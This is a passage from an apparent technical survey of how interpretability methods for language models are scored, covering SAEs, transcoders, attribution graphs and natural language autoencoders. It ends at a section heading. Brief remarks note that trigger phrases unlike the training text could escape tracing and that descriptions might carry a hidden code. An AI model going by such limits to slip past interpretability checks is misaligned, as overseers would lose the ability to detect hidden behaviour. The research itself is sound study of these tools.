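Checking each input separately would also reveal it. A comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* suggests another way, which is to choose the most damaging swaps that the hypothesis allows. Always using 1 as the replacement would raise the average error to 3 and lower the score to 75%. Redwood Research proposes a related safeguard, in which an adversary adds detail to a hypothesis in whatever way changes the result most. A wrong hypothesis is less likely to get a high score in the worst case, but a worst-case score gives less information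 about how wrong a hypothesis is overall.

### Loss or KL divergence

Another remedy is to compare the description's outputs directly with the network's, using KL divergence. The difference between the two measures is a matter of weights. Suppose the network gives a possible next token the probability p, the description gives it q, and it actually comes next with frequency t. Then, summing over all tokens:

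- increase in loss = Σ t ln(p/q)
- KL divergence = Σ p ln(p/q)

The increase in loss can be zero or negative even when the description's outputs differ from the network's. Suppose two tokens are equally likely to come next. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the description gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The expected loss is the same for both, but the KL divergence is 0.08 nats. KL divergence is never negative, so a difference on one input cannot cancel a difference on another.

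Researchers disagree about whether average loss or KL divergence is the better measure. In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, defenders of average loss say people often want to know why a network performs well, perhaps to predict whether it will perform well elsewhere. Some of a network's output is noise, for instance because unrelated features interfere with one another. A description that left out the noise would have a higher KL divergence, even if it captured everything responsible for the network's performance. An untrained network is an extreme case, because its outputs are arbitrary, yet a description would have to reproduce them all to achieve a low KL divergence.

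The opposing argument is that a mechanism with no net effect on performance on one dataset may matter on another. A network might contain a check for an unusual exception, or some memorised answers, that neither helps nor hurts on the test data. A description that omits these recovers all the loss but could wrongly predict how the network will behave on new inputs.

The second argument is stronger for safety testing, because a tester looking for hidden behaviour cannot assume that whatever fails to improve the average loss is noise. KL divergence is therefore the better default, although averaging it still gives rare inputs very little weight. It also measures only outputs, so it cannot reveal missing components whose effects cancel out.

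### What SAE researchers report

Loss recovered relative to zero ablation remains common. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, includes it among its core metrics, along with KL divergence. By default, SAEBench measures loss recovered on 3,200 passages of web text, each 128 tokens long. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) uses both measures from SAEBench but describes them as insufficient for evaluating SAEs.

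Loss recovered means little without the number of active features, because a description can get a perfect score without simplifying anything. For example, SAEBench includes a comparison method that rewrites each activation using as many directions as the activation has entries. The reconstruction is exact, so the method recovers all the loss, but nearly every direction is active all the time.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) also uses zero ablation when comparing a standard SAE for Qwen2.5-3B with one whose dictionary has 293 times fewer learned values. The smaller SAE's score is 84% of the standard one's. Without the raw losses, it is hard to judge how much more loss the smaller SAE adds. For example, if the standard SAE scored 95% and zero ablation added 10 nats to the loss, the standard SAE would add 0.5 nats and the smaller one about 2.

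*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the change in loss itself, alongside the variance explained, for SAEs trained on Qwen3 chat models. Allowing more active features generally improved the loss but had little effect on variance explained, so measuring loss revealed differences that variance explained largely missed. The test data were educational web pages, so the results may not be a good guide to how the altered models answer users.

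Two SAEs can recover similar fractions of the loss even when most of their features don't closely match. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. Loss recovered was only modestly lower with 5 million tokens than with 500 million, and generally very close with 25 or 50 million. But for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features after 5 million tokens closely matched those of the SAE trained on 500 million, and 29% did after 50 million.

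Part of the agreement in loss recovered may come from the zero-ablation scale, which gives most working SAEs similar scores. Some of the mismatch in features would occur even if the SAEs were trained on equal amounts of data, because SAEs that start from different random values learn substantially different features. Even so, a high score doesn't show that an SAE's list of features is correct, because two SAEs can do almost the same damage to a model's predictions while dividing its activations into mostly different parts.

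## Reconstruction error in sparse dictionaries

Training pushes an SAE to reconstruct activations, so the most direct test is how closely it does so. For an activation x, its reconstruction x̂ and the average activation x̄:

fraction of variance unexplained = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

The variance explained is 1 minus the ratio of the activations' average squared distance from their reconstructions to their average squared distance from their mean. This is the usual coverage formula, with squared distance as D and a baseline that always guesses the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 400 from their mean and 60 from their reconstructions, the SAE explains 85% of the variance.

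The unexplained 15% can contain several things. Suppose the activation at the word "Debrecen" is 3 times a "city" direction plus 1 times a "Hungarian" direction, plus a small remainder spread thinly over thousands of directions. An SAE has a feature for cities but none for Hungarian things, and reconstructs the activation as 2.7 times the city direction. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, divide errors like this into three parts:

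- Absent features are those the SAE has not learned, such as the Hungarian direction.
- The dense part is whatever a few active features cannot represent. It may be noise, or it may be structure that does not lie along a few fixed directions.
- Introduced error is the SAE's own mistake, such as the missing 0.3 of the city direction.

Variance explained does not distinguish between features missing from the dictionary, error the dictionary introduces, and noise, although they call for different responses. A larger dictionary might learn the missing features and better training might reduce the introduced error, but the noise does not need to be explained.

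The score also gives very little weight to rare features. If a feature accounts for a fifth of the variance on the tokens where it is active, but is active on only one token in 100,000, leaving it out lowers the variance explained by 0.0002 percentage points. SAEs tend to learn frequent features first. This helps explain why, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three types of SAE explained 71% of the variance in artificial data but recovered only 7% to 9% of its features.

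### One direction can dominate the score

Variance explained gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. In many language models, activations vary far more along one direction than along all the others combined. Massive activations cause this. They are unusually large values in a few entries of the activation at a few positions, often the first token. Attention heads put much of their attention on these positions.

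Suppose 99 tokens lie at a squared distance of 1 from the mean and one token lies at 9,901. An SAE that reconstructs only that one token explains 99% of the variance.

Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan measure how much error this can hide in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They split every activation and every reconstruction error into a part along the main direction (the one with the most variance, also called the first principal component) and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of the two parts add up. Let E₁ and V₁ be the mean squared error and the variance along the main direction, and E₂ and V₂ the same quantities for everything else. Then:

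total error = (E₁ + E₂) / (V₁ + V₂) = w₁ × (E₁ / V₁) + (1 − w₁) × (E₂ / V₂)

The main direction's share of the variance is w₁ = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂). The total error is therefore w₁ times the error on the main direction plus (1 − w₁) times the error elsewhere, with each error measured as a fraction of the variance there.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the main direction accounts for 99.888% of the variance (w₁). The SAE reconstructs this direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. It leaves 33.0% of the remaining variance unexplained, but that remainder is only 0.112% of the total, so it adds just 0.00112 × 0.330 = 0.00037 to the total error. The SAE therefore explains 99.96% of the variance overall. The total error understates the error outside the main direction by a factor of about 1 / (1 − w₁), or 890. A description containing only each activation's position along the main direction,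 one number per token, would explain 99.89% of the variance.

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with 64 active features on a middle layer of each model. These are the results for seven of them:

| Model | Main direction's share of variance | Variance explained | Unexplained outside the main direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% |
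| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 22.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.72% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% |

Of the seven SAEs, the one for Qwen explains the largest share of variance and the one for Gemma-2-9B explains the smallest. When the main direction is excluded, the Qwen SAE ranks last and the Gemma-2-9B SAE ranks third.

The networks depend on the main direction. When Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's value along it with the overall average, the loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 nats in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. When they instead used the average for the token's position in the text, Llama's loss returned to 2.60, so in Llama the direction carries almost no information about the text's content. Qwen's loss fell only to 4.44, so position alone does not determine the value there. A score that mostly measures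 this direction is a poor measure of how well the SAE captures a text's content.

Massive activations also affect which features look important. An SAE can reconstruct the main direction equally well with one feature that points along it or with two that point partly along it and whose sideways parts cancel. Different training runs produce different combinations. Ablating one feature of such a pair leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which makes the network's predictions much worse, so the ablated feature ranks as highly important. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no close match in an SAE from another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

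### Released dictionaries and a correction

The effect is smaller in most released SAEs. In Gemma Scope 2, Google's SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, the fraction of variance left unexplained was typically about 2.1 times as large outside the main direction as it was overall. For example, one SAE for a middle layer of Gemma-3-1B explained 87.6% of the total variance and 72.6% of the variance outside the main direction. The typical ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs.

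Preprocessing accounts for much of the difference. OpenAI's SAEs rescale every activation to a standard length before encoding it, which removes most of the effect of massive activations. Delisle and Tan scored one of these SAEs and found a ratio of 1.03 on the rescaled activations but 10.9 on the original ones.

The choice of test tokens can matter as much. For one SAE from the Qwen Scope collection, leaving out the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations lowered the variance explained from 85% to 72%. A released SAE for Pythia-160M explained 97.6% of the variance on passages of 128 tokens but 88.1% on passages of 2,049 tokens, where first tokens make up a much smaller share. Outside the main direction, it did slightly better on the long passages, explaining 82.2% of the variance compared with 80.6% on the short ones.

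Leaving out the first token of each passage is an easy remedy that works only for some models. It cuts the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Delisle and Tan's correction, described in the previous section, removes the main direction before applying the SAE and restores it afterwards. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the unexplained variance outside the main direction from 33.0% to 21.8%. The standard SAE had used about 63 of its 64 active features on the main direction whenever a token had massive activations. In the other models, the error outside the main direction fell by only 0.8% to 4.9% of its previous value. But the correction made important features much more reproducible. In Qwen, the share of the top 50 features with a close match in another run rose from 6% to 99.5%.

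Correcting only the score is easier, because it just requires reporting the error outside the main direction, and it can change which SAE looks better. Delisle and Tan also tried whitening, which rescales activations so that they vary by more similar amounts in every direction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening reduced the error outside the main direction by 39% and gave the model a lower loss when they inserted the SAE (2.465 nats instead of 2.505). But it made the total error 2.4 times as large, so choosing by variance explained would have favoured the unwhitened SAE despite its higher loss.

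### Predicting the unexplained part

Even without massive activations, good SAEs leave a substantial share of the variance unexplained. Researchers often call this remainder "dark matter". The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that published dark matter figures are not interchangeable because they measure several different quantities.

Engels and colleagues studied the reconstruction error of SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They used only tokens after the 200th in each passage, so massive activations at the first token cannot explain their results. For each SAE, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the error vector from the original activation, then tested it on held-out activations.

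The headline result is that the regressions could predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length, but individual SAEs varied. R² ranged from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for its squared length.

A linear function of the activation can predict much of an SAE's error. This is informative because the error always depends on the activation, the SAE's only input, but need not depend on it linearly. When the SAE lacks a feature, the error lies along that feature's direction, and a linear function can compute how far the activation extends in that direction. The error the SAE itself introduces depends on which features it switches on, which is not a linear function of the activation. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that the linearly predictable part of the error consists mostly of absent features and dense structure, and the rest mostly of error the SAE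 introduces.

To test this interpretation, they used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, because the features in a reconstruction are known exactly. They hid some of the features, added noise to imitate the dense part and the introduced error, and checked whether the regression method could recover the amount of each. Its estimates correlated at 0.98 with the amount of dense noise and 0.90 with the amount of introduced error. But the method did not work as expected when they built the artificial activations from random vectors instead of SAE features, so the interpretation depends on real features resembling the ones that SAEs have already found.

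Further evidence modestly supports the same conclusion. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error, and these left 54% of the linearly predictable part and 59% of the other part unexplained. Features from the linearly predictable part scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test.

Both parts of the error increase the model's loss. When the researchers added either part back to the reconstruction, the loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size. Predicting an error also doesn't explain it, because the regression for Gemma-2-9B has nearly 13 million weights that nobody has interpreted.

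### Whether larger dictionaries will close the gap

Engels and colleagues found that the unexplained part consists partly of features that a larger dictionary would learn. As dictionaries grew, with the number of active features held roughly fixed, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank. In the middle layers they studied most closely, the rest stayed about the same size.

Larger SAEs failed mostly on the same contexts as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant gave a good prediction of a large SAE's squared error on that token. If the larger SAEs had been learning whatever the smaller ones found hardest, the pattern of errors would have changed more.

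These results fit an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues about SAEs for GPT-4, which *The Geometric Wall* (2026) writes as:

error = A × n^(−α) + B

Here n is the number of features in the dictionary, and A, α and B all depend on how many features are active at once. As the dictionary grows, the first term shrinks and the error approaches a floor of B. Suppose the first term is 10% of the variance for a dictionary of 16,000 features, B is 15% and α is 0.25. A dictionary 16 times larger halves the first term, which reduces the error from 25% to 20%. Another 16-fold increase reduces it only to 17.5%.

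One possible reason for the floor is that some of the variation is spread over too many directions for a sparse description to capture. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves a limit for variation spread evenly over about d directions. If the SAE's features are perpendicular to one another and only K can be active at once, the SAE captures at most about K × ln(d) / d of that variation. With 64 active features and 4,000 directions, this limit is about 13%.

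A larger dictionary may also use its extra directions for things it already represents. Some features may lie on a curved surface, such as a circle, rather than along one direction, and an SAE can keep adding directions to approximate the curve more finely. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) works out when this would happen. If the error on a curved feature falls quickly as the SAE adds directions, compared with how quickly features become rarer, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If the error falls slowly by comparison, much of the extra size goes into dividing common features more finely. In experiments with artificial data, one type of SAE stopped adding directions to a curved feature after about two per dimension when the points varied in their distance from the origin, so the problem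 may be less common than the theory allows.

Other ways to reduce the error have had mixed success:

- Allowing more active features reduced the part that the regressions could not predict, but it makes each description longer.
- Searching for a better combination of existing features for each activation reduced the total error by 3% to 5% and left that same part almost unchanged.
- Training on a narrow subject can help. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained on clinical text for Gemma-2-9B left a smaller error than Gemma Scope's, and less of it was linearly predictable.

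Larger dictionaries will probably explain more, but they are unlikely to explain everything while keeping only a few dozen features active. The evidence for a fixed floor on the error is still limited because it is extrapolated from existing SAEs. In the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined, the part of the error they could not predict also shrank a little as dictionaries grew.

### Errors of equal size with unequal effects

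Two reconstruction errors of the same size can have different effects on a network's output. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions, and with random points at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. He called the errors pathological because they suggested that SAEs were systematically losing something the network needed.

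Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the result but found that much of it came from using random errors as the comparison. A random error is spread equally across all directions, including many in which real activations hardly vary and to which the network may hardly respond. If GPT-2 small were sensitive to only 50 of its 768 activation directions, a random error would have 6.5% of its squared length in those 50. An SAE error of the same overall size with 20% of its squared length there would do about three times as much damage.

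Lee and Heimersheim's fairer comparison shifts the activation by the difference between two other activations from unrelated text, scaled to the length of the SAE's error. These shifts usually affected the output about as much as the SAE's errors did. In layer 6 the two effects were nearly equal for most of the SAEs tested, but the comparison varied considerably between layers, and they do not explain why.

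The errors are therefore less mysterious than they first seemed, but on this evidence they still damage the output about as much as mixing in a random difference between two unrelated activations. An SAE should do better than that, because it is supposed to keep what matters and discard what does not.

A related experiment was more favourable to SAE reconstructions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved one activation gradually towards either a second activation or the SAE's reconstruction of that second activation, and looked for the point where the network's behaviour changed sharply. The results were almost identical, but a small systematic shift suggests that the reconstructions had lost some information.

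Conversely, a large reconstruction error can do little damage. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trained SAEs to preserve the network's output instead of the activations they receive. One version also had to preserve the activations in later layers. At a similar increase in loss, both versions reproduced the directions of the original activations significantly worse than ordinary SAEs did.

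Variance explained is a poor measure of whether an SAE's features can predict behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at the same point in Gemma-3-1B on three tasks, including copying text and matching verbs to subjects. It tested how well the combined effects of features explain the network's behaviour. The correlation between unexplained variance and errors in the sign of the predicted effect was between −0.11 and −0.01 across the tasks, so a better reconstruction did not mean fewer such errors.

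When researchers trace circuits through SAE features, they have to include the reconstruction error as an extra node. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) notes that this node is often among the most important.

### A bound on the output error

A theorem does connect reconstruction error to output error. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, divide a network into an early part, which produces the activation z, and a later part g, which turns z into the output. The later part has a Lipschitz constant L if, for any two activations z and z′:

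‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ L × ‖z − z′‖

In other words, g never magnifies the distance between two activations by more than a factor of L. Taking z′ to be the reconstruction of z gives a limit on how much the output can change on each input. Squaring both sides, averaging over inputs and taking the square root gives the theorem:

output error ≤ L × reconstruction error

Both errors are root mean squares. If L is 5 and the reconstruction error is 0.2, the output error is at most 1. The bound depends on the absolute size of the reconstruction error, which can be large even when an SAE explains 99.96% of the variance, if the total variance is very large.

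The bound is often loose because L measures the network's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction. Suppose the output is 10a + 0.1b, where a and b are the two entries of the activation, so L is about 10. If the SAE gets a exactly right and is off by 1 on b, the output changes by 0.1, but the bound allows a change of up to about 10.

Kůr and colleagues used five kinds of dictionary to compare the actual output error with the bound in ResNet-50, an image classifier. The error was about a quarter of the bound just before the network's final layer, and about a tenth one stage earlier, before the network averages over positions in the image. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that have little effect on the final layer's output, and at the earlier stage the errors at different positions partly cancelled.

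These tests covered only the end of the network, where L is easy to compute exactly. An SAE in the middle of a language model has many layers after it. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) explains that the usual way to bound L for all of these layers is to multiply their constants. If each of 32 layers can at most double a difference, the bound is over 4 billion.

The true constant can be far smaller than the product of the layers' constants, because one layer may shrink a difference that the previous layer magnified. Suppose one layer doubles a and halves b, while the next halves a and doubles b. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every activation unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the product is about a million and the true constant is still 1.

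Transformers make the problem worse. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant unless its inputs are bounded. Normalising activations before each attention layer bounds its inputs but can itself magnify differences. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) shows that layer normalisation has a finite Lipschitz constant. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of an activation's entries and divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is their variance and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.00001 and the entries are almost equal, this magnifies a small difference by a factor of about 316. Real activations may never come close to this case, but a bound that holds for all possible activations has to allow for it at every layer.

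## Rebuilding the computation with transcoders or English text

An SAE only has to reconstruct the activation it receives. A transcoder has a harder task. It receives the input to one of the network's MLP layers (also known as feed-forward layers) and has to predict the layer's output using only a few active features. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write this as two steps:

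- features = f(W₁ × input + b₁)
- predicted output = W₂ × features + b₂

Training sets the weights W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂, and the function f keeps most features at zero.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built on this idea in *Circuit Tracing*, which introduces a method of the same name. They trained cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Their largest for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

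### A match that proves nothing

The simplest test is to run the network with the transcoders in place of its MLP layers. This is much harder than reconstructing one layer at a time, because an error in an early layer changes the input to every later transcoder. The best replacement for the 18-layer model gave the same top token as the original on 50% of prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. Excluding the easy tokens probably lowered the score. The model's mistakes were also excluded, so the score doesn't measure whether the replacement reproduces those mistakes, which many circuits fail to do. The replacement kept the original attention layers, so the 50% is a score for the transcoders and those layers together.

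To study a single prompt, the researchers use a different model, called a local replacement model. They build it in three steps:

1. Run the original network on the prompt and record each MLP layer's output, where each attention head attended, and the factors used to normalise activations.
2. Run the transcoders on the same activations and record how far each prediction is from the true MLP output.
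3. Add each of these errors back as a constant, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed.

Each layer's output is then

transcoder's prediction + (true output − transcoder's prediction)

The transcoder's prediction plus the added error always equals the true output, so the local replacement model matches the network exactly on the prompt it was built for. If the true output is 5 and the transcoder predicts 4, the added error is 1. A transcoder that always predicted 0 would have an error of 5 and the match would still be exact, so an exact match is no evidence that the features explain anything.

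### Replacement and completeness scores

With attention and normalisation fixed, effects add up, and the researchers can draw them as an attribution graph. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible next tokens, and an error node for each error added back. The edges show how much each node adds to or subtracts from a later one. For example, Hanna and Ameisen gave the model Qwen-3 14B the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", and it continued with "an". In the graph, features for "accountant" feed into features that favour "an" over "a".

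Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph accounts for where the error came from. Two scores measure how much the output depends on them. To compute either, a tester ignores the signs of the edges and rescales each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, give concise definitions, which amount to the following:

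- **Replacement score:** the share of influence on the output that runs all the way from the prompt's tokens through features alone.
- **Completeness score:** the share of each node's incoming influence that does not come from error nodes, averaged over nodes in proportion to their influence on the output.

Suppose a graph has a single chain in which a token activates feature A, A activates feature B, and B raises the output:

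| Node | Share from the previous node | Share from an error node | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Feature B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Feature A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |

The two scores are:

- replacement = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36
- completeness = (1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.72 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.9 + 0.72) = 0.76

Completeness is higher because it gives credit for every step that features account for, while a path counts towards replacement only if it avoids error nodes all the way back to the prompt. The definitions imply an exact relationship:

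1 − completeness = (1 − replacement) / average path length

Path length is the number of steps from the output back to a token or an error node, and it averages 2.62 in this example. Completeness is never lower than replacement. The two are equal only if error nodes have no influence on the output or if everything affects the output in one step. Longer paths raise completeness without reducing the influence of error nodes.

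In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the cross-layer transcoder's graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. For the same prompt, a graph built from ordinary transcoders, one per layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. The completeness scores are almost equal, although 63% of the influence in the second graph starts at error nodes, compared with 39% in the first. Ordinary transcoders also tend to produce longer paths. On another prompt, their paths averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer version.

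Ignoring signs can inflate both scores. Suppose two features contribute +10 and −9 to a node and an error contributes +1, for a total of 2. The error supplies half of the total but counts as only 1/20 of the incoming influence. A dictionary whose features often cancel each other out could therefore score well while errors determine many of the results.

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The transcoders explained 70% to 80% of the variance. The replacement and completeness scores are higher than the 0.61 and 0.80 in Anthropic's example, but the models and prompts differ. Prompt length alone may affect the scores. When Der and colleagues scored graphs for conversations of two, four and six turns, both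 scores rose with the number of turns, but the researchers have not established why.

A score for a whole graph also doesn't apply to the simplified version that people read. Ameisen and colleagues give the completeness of one graph after different amounts of pruning:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams in their paper simplify the graphs further by combining features into a few labelled groups and leaving out features that are necessary but uninteresting. The researchers deliberately do not score these diagrams, so a graph with a completeness of 0.95 may lead to a published explanation that covers much less.

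### Frozen attention and unusual prompts

The graphs include the information that attention heads move from one token to another, but not why the heads attended to those tokens. Neither score counts this omission, so even a graph with a perfect replacement score would leave it out. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction. It does not show that a head attended to "Sally" because the word came after "Aunt", which is the whole mechanism of the two-head copying circuit described earlier.

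The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the text after "(B)", but not to anything that identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found that frozen attention made their graphs essentially useless in many cases.

It can also make a negative result hard to interpret. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, traced how Qwen-3 models record facts about a user and later answer questions from them. For the smallest model, the replacement model chose the same top token 98.7% of the time. The smallest model itself answered 34% of the questions correctly, yet ablating the ten main features found for recording facts or for answering had no clear effect beyond ablating random features. Mao and colleagues limit their conclusion to the MLP layers because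 they did not trace attention.

The graphs also omit inactive features by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress a feature that represents being unable to answer. The model may make something up because this feature stayed off, but a graph of active features would not show that.

Average scores are a poor guide to unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues computed their average scores on 260 short passages of ordinary text. They also tried a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitalisation. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace the refusal back to the request. A trigger phrase could cause the same problem if it was unlike the text used to train the transcoders.

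### Changing a feature to test the graph

The local replacement model always matches the network on the original prompt, so a useful test has to change something. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to an activation in both models and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). But the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over further layers.

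Larger transcoders were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the effects of interventions and much worse at predicting their size, even though they had lower reconstruction errors and higher replacement and completeness scores. A team that chose a transcoder by the standard scores could therefore pick one that predicts these effects less accurately.

In a more encouraging test, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features. The influence shown in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. But this test and the previous one kept attention fixed in the original network too, so neither could reveal effects that work by changing where a head attends.

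Some of the agreement is also close to automatic. If a graph has an edge from A to B, suppressing A will nearly always reduce B, because the same fixed weights determine both the edge and the result. The real test is whether B's change then affects C and the final answer as the graph predicts. The case studies mostly support the graphs on this point, in broad terms. For the sum 36 + 59, suppressing features for the final 6 in 36 changed only the last digit of Haiku's answer, from 95 to 98. But the researchers usually changed groups of features and chose the range of layers with the largest effect, which makes a positive result easier to get.

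### Turning an activation into English and back

A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of features with a paragraph of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two modified copies of the model under study:

- The verbaliser receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
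- The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.

The researchers first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They then trained the two together. The reconstructor learned to reduce its squared error, and the verbaliser learned by trial and error to write descriptions that the reconstructor could use. A penalty discouraged the verbaliser from moving too far from its initial writing style.

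The score is the variance explained, as for an SAE, with all activations rescaled to the same length. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end for the Claude models tested. So imitating summaries of the input was enough to reach a substantial part of the final score, before any training to describe the activation itself.

The score doesn't require the text to make sense to a person. In early experiments without the training on summaries, some runs produced increasingly garbled text while the variance explained went up. To check for a hidden code in the final versions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

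The descriptions also became more useful as the score rose. The researchers tested whether readers could use them to work out things such as a user's occupation. Results improved during training on all five evaluations, although some gains were small. The score is a less reliable guide to usefulness when comparing different models. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 explained less variance than those for two smaller Claude models but did best on four of the five evaluations.

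### False claims in the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to extract the descriptions' claims about the input text and check them against that text. They found false claims at what they call a "substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat during training even as the variance explained rose.

Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For a passage on Korean history, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a historical record that the passage did not name. Claims were more often true when they described general themes rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at several nearby tokens. The researchers therefore advise readers to look for recurring themes and not to rely on single details.

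They also deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant claims worsened it more than deleting irrelevant ones. These differences held on average but were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

A false claim in a description can improve its score. Suppose a description that mentions only "Korean court history" explains 70% of an activation's variance. Adding the name of a record that does not appear in the passage might move the reconstruction closer to other activations for Korean court history and raise the score to 72%.

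The steering check tests whether the words in a description relate to the model's behaviour. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and its usual second line ended in "rabbit". The description of the model's activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation.

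With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The difference between the two descriptions evidently captured something that affects the rhyme, but the reconstruction was not a working substitute for the original activation.

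In a second experiment, Opus 4.6 was asked for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, without naming the desired answer, and steered with the difference between the original and edited versions. This made odd answers much more common and worked better than comparable steering in a random direction. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

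### Identifying a state and describing it

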